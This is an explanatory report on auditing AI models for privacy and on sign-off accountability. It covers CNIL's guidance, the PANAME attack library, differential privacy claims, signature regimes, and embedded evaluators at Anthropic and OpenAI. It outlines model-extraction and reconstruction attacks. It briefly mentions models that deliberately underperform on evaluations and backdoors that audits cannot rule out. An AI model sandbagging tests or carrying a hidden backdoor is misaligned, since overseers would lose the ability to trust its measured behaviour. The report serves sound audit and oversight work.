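CNIL illustrates the fourth decision with a hospital much like Anna's. The hospital takes a language model trained on public text and fine-tunes it on medical reports from which it has removed direct identifiers. Simple queries to the model extract personal data from the public text, but none from the reports. The hospital can stop testing there if it assumes the reports are just as easy to extract and protects the model accordingly. Or it can try stronger attacks to find out how exposed the reports are.

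CNIL expects a developer's documentation to include the data protection impact assessment (or the reasons for not making one), the data protection officer's advice, the remaining risks, and the measures taken for each source of training data. It should also describe attackers of different strengths and give theoretical reasons why the model should resist them. Attack results should be included in most cases for a model, and always for a system built around a model that is not anonymous.

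When a system contains a model that is subject to the GDPR, a claim that the system is anonymous covers only the system's use, not the model itself. CNIL recommends that the provider share enough of its analysis for customers to check the claim. Basing the claim on a filter is risky because filters that block exact copies can miss near copies. CNIL also wants tests of the system to include attacks whose results are probabilistic, so testing one output per prompt may not be enough.

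If someone later extracts personal data from a supposedly anonymous model, the provider must consider whether a data breach has occurred. It must notify CNIL within 72 hours if the breach is likely to put people at risk, and inform those people if the risk is high. CNIL says a provider may escape liability if its original analysis was sufficient and well documented, an unforeseeable advance made the attack possible, and the provider responded properly. In serious cases, though, CNIL may require the provider to retrain or remove the model.

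### PANAME

Few companies have staff who can run all these attacks. CNIL and its partners said they launched *PANAME* (2025), short for Privacy Auditing of AI Models, because the research was scattered over many papers, the published code needed a lot of work before a company could use it, and no common framework existed for programming the tests.

Four public bodies shared the work. PEReN, the French government's centre of expertise on digital platforms, was mainly responsible for writing the software. The cybersecurity agency ANSSI contributed its knowledge of attacks, and IPoP, a research project led by the computer science institute Inria, provided scientific direction. CNIL managed the project and supplied the legal framework.

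In early 2026 the partners sought volunteers to try the library through *Appel à manifestation d'intérêt (AMI)* (2026), a call for expressions of interest. On the application form, they asked volunteers what data and model they had, what access the library would get, and whether they could supply reference models for the attacks that need them. They also warned that the tests may themselves count as processing personal data. A hospital that tries to extract Anna's notes for an audit is still handling her notes. Volunteers had to use lawfully obtained models and data, work in a secure environment and make no decision about any individual based on the results.

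About thirty companies took part in the trial, according to Data Governance Signal's *CNIL, Inria, PEReN and ANSSI release PANAME, an open-source library*. The partners published the first version on 7 December 2026, as Lausson (2026) reported in *C'est quoi PANAME, ce nouvel outil français qui attaque les IA*. An audit with the library has five steps:

1. Connect the library to the model. It can work through an interface like OpenAI's, or with model files in two common formats.
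2. Set up the dataset.
3. Run the attacks, with either black-box or white-box access.
4. Calculate measures of risk.
5. Generate a report.

Besides membership inference, the library includes attribute inference and data reconstruction. In attribute inference, the attacker knows part of a person's record and tries different values for the rest. For example, an attacker who knows Anna's age, sex and postcode might combine them first with an income of €20,000 and then with €80,000. If the model gives a much more confident prediction with €80,000, the attacker may conclude that this is her real income. In reconstruction, the attacker tries to recreate the data itself. CNIL describes an attacker who starts with random grey pixels and repeatedly adjusts them to make a face-recognition model more confident that the picture shows a certain man. Eventually, a blurred but recognisable face appears.

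A shared library should make audits cheaper and easier to compare, but the second step still depends on the user, who could repeat WikiMIA's mistake of choosing non-members that are newer than the training data. A company that can't supply reference models may also be limited to weaker attacks. The partners warn that a negative result can't definitively rule out a leak. They plan a scientific challenge and, in early 2027, a practical workshop.

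### How to read a differential privacy claim

In the United States, Near and colleagues wrote guidelines for NIST to help non-specialists judge products described as differentially private. The guidelines are not law, and following them does not lead to a certificate. They arrange the things to check in a "differential privacy pyramid", with ε and the unit of privacy at the top. The protection these provide depends on the layers below, which include correct algorithms and software, a suitable choice of whom to trust, and the security of the original data.

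Anyone who reads "ε = 1.26" in the hospital's brochure should therefore first ask for the value of δ and for the unit. If the unit is one scan, the guarantee for a patient with k scans is weaker:

ε_k = k·ε

δ_k = δ · (e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1)

With δ = 0.00001, a patient with two scans has a guarantee of ε = 2.52 and δ of about 0.000045. For a patient with ten scans, ε is 12.6 and the formula gives a δ of about 1.2, which guarantees nothing because no probability exceeds 1. The hospital might get a better figure by analysing its training run with whole patients as the unit, but it can't quote the single-scan figure for patients.

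A patient's total privacy loss also depends on what else the hospital has released. If it trains a second model on the same scans with the same settings, the simplest rule is to add the two losses, so the pair has ε = 2.52 even for a patient with one scan. Models that the hospital trained only to choose its settings also add to the loss if their results influenced the final model.

Near and colleagues use the term "privacy hazards" for common mistakes in turning the mathematics into a working product. Rounding errors in the noise are one example, and a program's running time can be another. Neither flaw changes the ε that the developer advertises. If a query takes a second longer whenever Anna's record is in the database, someone who times the query can learn that she is there, however much noise the program adds to the answer.

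The reader also has to know who sees the data before noise is added. In the central model, patients give the hospital their real records and trust it to protect them. In the local model, each patient randomises their own data first, as Anna did in the survey, so they need to trust the hospital much less. The hospital uses DP-SGD in the central model, where it limits what the trained weights reveal but doesn't stop a thief from copying the scans off the hospital's server.

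NIST's guidelines deal with proofs and CNIL's method mainly with attack tests, so the two complement each other. CNIL treats differential privacy as one of several ways to reduce privacy risk and does not specify an ε at which a model becomes anonymous.

### Statements that somebody has to sign

Under the GDPR, the hospital keeps its analysis and shows it to the authority. Some other laws also require a formal statement from a person or company, and two of them could affect a business that builds and uses a model to choose among job applicants in California and the EU.

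California's privacy regulations require a business to assess the risks before it uses automated technology for significant decisions such as hiring, or processes personal information to train such technology. The business must then submit a report, signed by an executive, to the state's privacy agency. The EU's AI Act requires the provider of a "high-risk" system, a category that includes most hiring tools, to sign a declaration of conformity and keep it for ten years.

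| | California risk assessment | EU declaration of conformity |
|---|---|---|
| Who signs | A member of executive management who is directly responsible for compliance with the risk-assessment rules and knows enough to give accurate information | A named person, on behalf of the provider |
| What they state | The business carried out the required assessments, and the information submitted is true | The system meets the Act's requirements and, if it processes personal data, EU data protection law |
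| If it is false | The signer declares under penalty of perjury; a knowingly false statement can mean up to four years in prison | The company can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaching its duties as a provider, and up to €7.5 million or 1% for misleading answers to authorities |
| Dates | In force since 1 January 2026; assessments of existing activities due by 31 December 2027; first reports due by 1 April 2028 | In the Act as adopted in 2024, 2 August 2026 for uses such as hiring and 2 August 2027 for products such as medical devices |

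In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the EU dates in the table to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest, so a provider has to check the current version of the Act for its deadline.

The Californian signature puts the signer at more personal risk but gives less information about the model. The executive confirms that the assessments took place and that the submitted facts, such as the number of assessments and the categories of information they covered, are correct, so an executive could sign truthfully even if the hiring model leaked applicants' records. The business has to hand over the assessments themselves only if the agency or the attorney general asks for them, and it then has 30 days to do so.

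The European declaration is about the system itself, and the provider that draws it up takes responsibility for the system's compliance. For most hiring tools, though, the provider also carries out the assessment behind the declaration, with no outside body involved. The Act's fines apply to the company, and any penalty for the person who signed would have to come from national law.

Neither law requires the people who built the model to sign. California comes closer, because its regulations require a business to include in the assessment the employees whose work involves the processing. The executive signs, but an engineer who decides how to collect the applicants' data, for instance, must give that information to the people conducting the assessment.

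## The case for involving builders in audit and sign-off

The Californian executive and the European provider sign for systems that other people built. Often only an engineer who signs nothing knows the facts behind those signatures, such as how the training program chose its batches. One remedy is to have the builders take part in the audit and sign for what they know. The argument for it has four premises:

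- Some properties of a model are facts about how people made it.
- The builders know those facts, and often nobody else does.
- Automated scores leave them out.
- A person who signs for a fact becomes answerable for it, and so takes more care to get it right.

### How far the premises hold

There is good support for the claim that verifying privacy and deletion requires knowing how a model was trained, since two training runs with different protections can produce the same weights. This isn't true of every property. For example, an outside auditor can measure how often a model selects men and women without talking to its builders, and their sign-off adds little to that measurement.

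Builders know things that outsiders can't find out for themselves, such as which folders went into the dataset. But that knowledge may be split among them. Suppose the engineer who wrote the hospital's data loader knows that it shuffles the scans, while the statistician who calculated ε assumed Poisson sampling. Each could describe their own work truthfully, and the published ε would still be wrong. Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020) warn in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* that complex systems often fail this way, through a combination of decisions that each made sense in their own limited context.

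Developers may also fail to disclose what they know. Reuel and colleagues looked at cases in which a developer and an outside party had both reported results. The outside parties had filled in 16.6% of the basic fields needed to rerun a test, while the developers had filled in 0.0%, although they presumably knew their own settings.

Scores omit such facts, but other automated checks can recover some of them. A record-and-replay test can find missing noise, and a zero-knowledge proof can establish that a run used the agreed clipping and sampling. Neither can show that the hospital's list of Anna's scans is complete, or that nobody trained an earlier model on the same data. A signature is most useful for facts like these. Fewer facts should need one as the tools improve, and a team that can supply a proof should not offer a signature instead.

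Evidence from accounting and aviation is mixed on the remaining claim, that signing makes people more careful.

### An internal audit, stage by stage

Raji and colleagues describe how builders and internal auditors can share the work before a product launches. They argue for internal audits mainly because employees can see intermediate models and training data and interview the people who made the decisions, while outside auditors could often only query a finished product.

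The process has five stages. Raji and colleagues assign documents to teams rather than signatures to individuals, so the last column of this table extends their scheme:

| Stage | Auditors produce | Builders supply | What a builder could sign for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Ethical review, assessment of social impact | Product requirements, the principles they intend to follow | What the model is for |
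| Mapping | List of the people involved, interviews | Overview of the system, history of its design | Which decisions they made |
| Artifact collection | Checklist of required documents | Documents on the model and its data | Where the data came from, and known gaps |
| Testing | Results of attacks, chart of risks by likelihood and severity | The system to be tested | That this is the version they plan to release |
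| Reflection | Final risk analysis, summary report | Plan to fix problems, written with the auditors | What they fixed and what they left |

Raji and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary products. One is a photo booth that takes a picture when people smile. The documents on its training data show that 77.8% of the faces belong to people aged 45 or younger, so the auditors know to test it on older faces. The remedy might be more varied training data, or a smile trigger that works only when the customer asks for it. The other product predicts child abuse. False alarms could separate families, and missed cases could leave a child in danger, so the choice between these errors is a value judgment, which an accuracy score doesn't show. In interviews, the auditors can ask who made that choice and why, and they may conclude that the company should cancel the product.

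Raji and colleagues advise against yes-or-no checklists, because people tick the boxes without thinking, and suggest asking designers to describe what they did. At the hospital, asking "Did you train with differential privacy?" would get an honest "yes", while asking for a description of how the program chooses each batch would reveal the shuffling.

A weakness of internal audits is that the auditors share an interest with the company they are checking, and their work can turn into reputation management. Companies outside heavily regulated industries also tend to build software in fast, repeated cycles that leave few documents to audit.

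### What documentation cards record

Builders could use several standard documents to share what they know with people outside the company. A model card describes a model's intended use and its performance for different groups of people. A datasheet describes a dataset, including how it was collected and whether there was an ethical review. *Audit Cards* (2025) proposes a similar record about the auditors, covering their expertise, how the company chose them, who paid them, and what access and resources they had.

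Reuel and colleagues developed evaluation cards, which bring together information about the model, the test and the test run. The cards deliberately leave out decisions that are rarely published, such as commitments made before a test, pilot runs and changes made partway through, because forms that ask for unpublished details have put people off in the past. They rely on other records for these decisions. Even so, the median benchmark had entries in only 10.7% of the documentation fields.

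Most of the omitted decisions are ones a builder would have to explain. A card also doesn't have to show who supplied each entry or how they knew it. A sign-off record adds that information.

### A sign-off record for a differential privacy claim

An engineer can only usefully sign off on a definite claim, and "this model is safe" is not definite enough. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, objects that the current talk of verifying and auditing AI companies is premature, because the companies don't make structured claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify. A claim of differential privacy is a better candidate for sign-off because all its terms are defined.

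Suppose the hospital trained its model on 60,000 scans from 24,000 patients and claims ε = 1.26. Its record might look like this:

| Item | Entry | Signed by | What an auditor can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit protected | One scan; some patients have several | Data manager | Number of scans per patient |
| Guarantee | ε = 1.26, δ = 0.00001 | Privacy engineer | Recalculate it from the settings |
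| Sampling actually used | Poisson; each scan enters each batch with probability 1% | Author of the data loader | The code, and the batch sizes in the log |
| Clipping and noise | Each scan's gradient clipped to C = 1; σ = 4, as a multiple of C | Training engineer | The code, with a record-and-replay test |
| Accounting method | Abadi and colleagues' method, 10,000 steps | Privacy engineer | Compare with a second accountant |
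| Code version | Hashes of the code, libraries, dataset and final weights | Release engineer | Compare with the model in the app |
| Audit result | ε ≥ 0.4 with 95% confidence; ε ≥ 3.1 for a model trained without noise | Outside auditor | Repeat the attack |
| Exclusions | Six earlier runs used to choose settings; the app's search index | Project lead | Compare with the computing logs |

The entry for sampling is easy to test. Under Poisson sampling, the number of scans in a batch varies around 600 with a standard deviation of about 24. If every batch in the log has exactly 600 scans, the program didn't use Poisson sampling. Varying sizes don't prove that the sampling was random, so the auditor still has to read the code.

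This entry also shows why several people should sign. If the engineer who wrote the data loader enters "shuffled", the privacy engineer can't sign for ε = 1.26 computed with an accounting method that assumes Poisson sampling. They would discover the mismatch while filling in the form, but might both miss it if an executive signed for everything.

The unit of privacy deserves the same attention, because a per-scan guarantee is weaker for a patient with several scans. For a patient with three scans, the standard conversion gives ε = 3.78 and δ of about 0.00017. That δ is too large for a dataset of 24,000 patients.

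The exclusions are the hardest entry to check because an auditor has to find something that nobody wrote down. The auditor may find a training run missing from the list by checking computing logs, but only if the hospital ran it on the same machines. The auditor can also question the builders separately and compare their answers.

Each signer should state whether they know the entry is true because they did the work, checked it, or heard it from a colleague. The project lead then signs to confirm that the entries fit together, and an executive signs to confirm that the hospital stands behind the claim and gave its staff enough time to check it.

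### Do signatures make people careful?

People may sign such forms without reading them. The closest precedent is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which the US Congress passed in 2002 after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. It requires the chief executive and finance chief of a listed company to certify that, to their knowledge, each quarterly and annual report contains no materially untrue statement, and that they have told the auditors about serious weaknesses in the company's controls. Knowingly signing a false certificate can lead to up to ten years in prison, and wilfully doing so to up to twenty.

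John Coates and Suraj Srinivasan reviewed more than 120 studies of the Act in *SOX after Ten Years* (2014). The quality of financial reporting appeared to have improved, but the evidence that the Act was the cause was weak. The Act also created a public board to oversee auditors and required companies to assess their internal controls, so even a clear improvement would not show that the signatures were responsible.

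A natural experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of the signature. In June 2002, before the Act passed, the US securities regulator ordered the heads of more than 900 large companies to certify their accounts under oath. Utpal Bhattacharya, Peter Groznik and Bruce Haslem (2007) found that investors hardly reacted to whether a company's head had certified. Beverly Hirtle (2006), however, found a small rise in the share prices of bank holding companies that certified. Banks' accounts are unusually hard for outsiders to judge, so a signature may carry more information where people can't easily check the facts. That would make sign-off more useful for private training than for accuracy, though share prices measure what investors learned, not how carefully anyone prepared the accounts.

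Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth, a hospital company, was the first chief executive tried under the certification rule, over a fraud of about $2.7 billion. Five former finance chiefs pleaded guilty. Scrushy's lawyers argued that subordinates had deceived him, and in 2005 a jury acquitted him on every count. An executive who signs "to my knowledge" is hard to convict without proof of what they knew. This supports asking for signatures from the people who did the work, though they may also sign falsely. One of the finance chiefs admitted certifying accounts that he knew were false.

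So a signature alone probably does little, which is why the hospital's record has each person sign a narrow statement that an auditor can compare with the code or the logs. Someone who falsely signs that the batches were drawn by Poisson sampling runs a real risk that the batch sizes will contradict them.

### Employees who certified for the regulator

Conflict of interest is a more serious objection. Builders want their product to launch, and their employer decides their pay and promotion. Boeing's 737 MAX is the best-known warning. Two of these aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, a system called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single sensor gave false readings.

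The US aviation regulator, the FAA, lets some employees of manufacturers approve parts of a design on its behalf. About 1,500 people at Boeing had this role, and an FAA office of fewer than 50 people oversaw them. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS, a flight-control system on the 737 MAX, activated unexpectedly, and he judged the result catastrophic. The official guidance assumed a response within four seconds. Several of the employees with delegated authority knew about the test, but a 2020 investigation by the US House transportation committee found no sign that any of them had told the FAA. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of these employees perceived potential undue pressure, and 29% feared consequences if they reported it.

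The transport department's inspector general concluded in 2021 that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. The Boeing employees to whom the FAA had delegated approval were supposed to give the agency inside knowledge, but their approval replaced the agency's own judgement.

This history is a strong argument against letting builders decide whether their own system passes, but a weaker one against asking them for facts, because people at Boeing had the fact that mattered. The FAA lacked a reliable way to get it. A law Congress passed in December 2020 tries to provide one. The FAA now approves the individual employees, who can contact the agency directly, and managers may not interfere with their work. The equivalent at the hospital would be for engineers to sign for the sampling and the noise, and for an auditor to decide whether the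 claim of ε = 1.26 holds. The engineers could speak to the auditor without their manager in the room.

### Honest mistakes

Honest builders also make mistakes, as the faults in privacy libraries written by experts show. A signature can't correct an error the signer hasn't noticed, and it may lead others to stop looking for errors.

Anthropic's risk reports on its own models provide two examples. The evaluator METR (2026) reviewed part of the February report and found that the company had counted a missing survey answer as a "no" and that the survey was too small to support much. METR judged that the report's evidence did not establish its conclusion of very low risk, but agreed with the conclusion because of evidence that had appeared since. In the August report, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap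 in a classifier for chemical and biological risks. An employee who signed for that safeguard during those months could have been sincere but mistaken.

A sign-off record makes mistakes easier to find and correct. METR could identify the miscounted answer because it had a specific statement to compare with the underlying survey. The record should also require signers to report their errors when they discover them, without punishing them for the errors, because punishment would give them a reason to keep quiet.

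### Blame and dissent

Once junior employees sign, a company can blame them when something goes wrong. After Sarbanes-Oxley, many executives began asking managers below them to sign supporting certificates, which can improve the information executives receive but also gives them someone to blame. After the 737 MAX crashes, US prosecutors charged only one individual, former Boeing chief technical pilot Mark Forkner, accusing him of misleading the FAA about the plane's MCAS flight-control software. His lawyers called him a scapegoat, and a jury acquitted him in 2022. Boeing settled a criminal charge in 2021 for about $2.5 billion, and the agreement stated that senior management had not facilitated the misconduct.

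This danger is smaller if each person signs only for facts they know themselves. The engineer who wrote the data loader signs for the sampling, and the executive has to sign for the decision to release the model and for any deadline that left no time for tests.

A builder must also be able to refuse to sign, or to record a disagreement, without losing their job. A dispute at OpenAI shows how hard it can be for outsiders to judge whether builders have this protection. On 9 October 2026 the company announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press article *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of its policies on sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking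 out".

The three researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders can't tell which account is right without seeing what the researchers shared and what the rules allowed. A company can have a legitimate reason to protect confidential information, and working on safety would not excuse a real breach. But even if OpenAI's account is correct, colleagues who don't know exactly what broke the rules may tell evaluators less. An audit agreement can reduce this uncertainty by stating in advance what builders may show to which evaluators, and by having someone outside the management chain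 review any dismissal that involves conversations with evaluators.

### Outsiders who work among the builders

Companies have recently tried to get both inside knowledge and independence by placing outside evaluators among their staff. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. It explained that it could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. Evaluators must have expertise and be independent, which rules out holding equity in the company. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team has six members, who received company equipment and workspace. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require redactions of certain sensitive findings.

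METR's other recent work for Anthropic had different terms. METR's (2026) summary of its tests of Claude Mythos 5.1 relied mainly on scores from 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview, supplemented by ten working days of access to the model. Anthropic could edit the draft, and METR signed off on the final text. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could veto the review but made no redactions. Readers of any such report need to know which terms applied, because a company can influence a text without redacting any of it.

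In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the assessor to delay publication. An assessor with excellent access might therefore still be unable to pursue an unexpected finding outside its scope, or to publish it before the model's release.

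The most informative example so far is METR's study of whether AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research, which METR's staff worked on at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, included around fifteen interviews and was unpaid, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) adds that METR's staff saw benchmark scores and training metrics for unreleased models but did not ask to try the models.

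METR could also compare the public and private versions of the same statement. Anthropic wrote in its public August report that AI had sped up its research considerably, but less than twofold. In the private version, as Brinsa recounts, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true factor could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

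The difference matters because a factor of two is Anthropic's warning threshold. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company's safety policy applies when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained earlier rate, plausibly because of AI. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found that the August report had understated the acceleration. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic stated in a securities filing on 10 November that it had met the threshold, based on progress it expected from future models rather than progress it had observed from current ones.

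This is good evidence for giving auditors access to both the builders and their records. The public statement may have been literally true, and no test of a released model could have shown that the statement left out the company's own doubts.

Readers could not check most of METR's reasoning, however. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions and indicate where redactions mattered. It judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. The public benchmark analysis alone gives a factor of 1.1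 to 2.9, depending on the assumptions, so readers have to trust METR for much of the rest of its reasoning.

Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check but defended them as protecting commercially sensitive details. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) would have preferred fewer redactions but accepts them as a condition of getting the report at all. He also suggests that Congress demand the full version, which would keep the details from competitors while letting someone other than Anthropic and METR check the conclusion.

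METR's independence has limits too. It takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of the leading ones, but it uses a lot of free access to their models. An evaluator that needs a company's permission for future evaluations also has a reason to stay on good terms with it.

### What each design can establish

Builders can audit a system alone, outsiders can audit it alone, or they can work together. For the hospital, the choice makes a large difference to some claims and very little to others:

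| Claim | Builders alone | Outsiders with queries alone | Builders and outsiders together |
|---|---|---|---|
| The training run satisfies ε = 1.26 | They can check the code and the proof, but others have only their word | They can sometimes refute it, but never confirm it | Outsiders check the proof, code and logs, and test canaries planted before training |
| The hospital removed all of Anna's scans | They can search every folder they remember | They can sometimes find a failed deletion | Builders list the folders, and outsiders search them and check the retraining |
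| Selection rates for men and women differ by less than 5 points | They can measure it, but may choose flattering data | They can measure it with suitable data | More representative data, and little else |
| The model has no backdoor | Only someone who planted one would know | They can find some backdoors, but can't rule them out | A jointly generated random seed and a proof of the run rule out some methods |

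Builders can also make an outsider's test easier to interpret. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it had to consider whether the results were misleading, for example because the model was deliberately underperforming. OpenAI answered an "assurance checklist", and METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* records that the answers made the evaluators more confident in their measurements. But METR had to rely on OpenAI to answer truthfully, whereas a system's outputs are direct evidence about it, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argues.

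Outside evaluators without inside access remain useful even where a joint audit is possible. They see less than embedded evaluators but, as Goyal and colleagues note, may be more independent. An embedded team can establish how a hospital trained its model. A researcher with an ordinary account, whom the hospital neither chose nor pays, can then check that the app on sale behaves like the audited model. If the two differ, the embedded team knows which sign-off to investigate.
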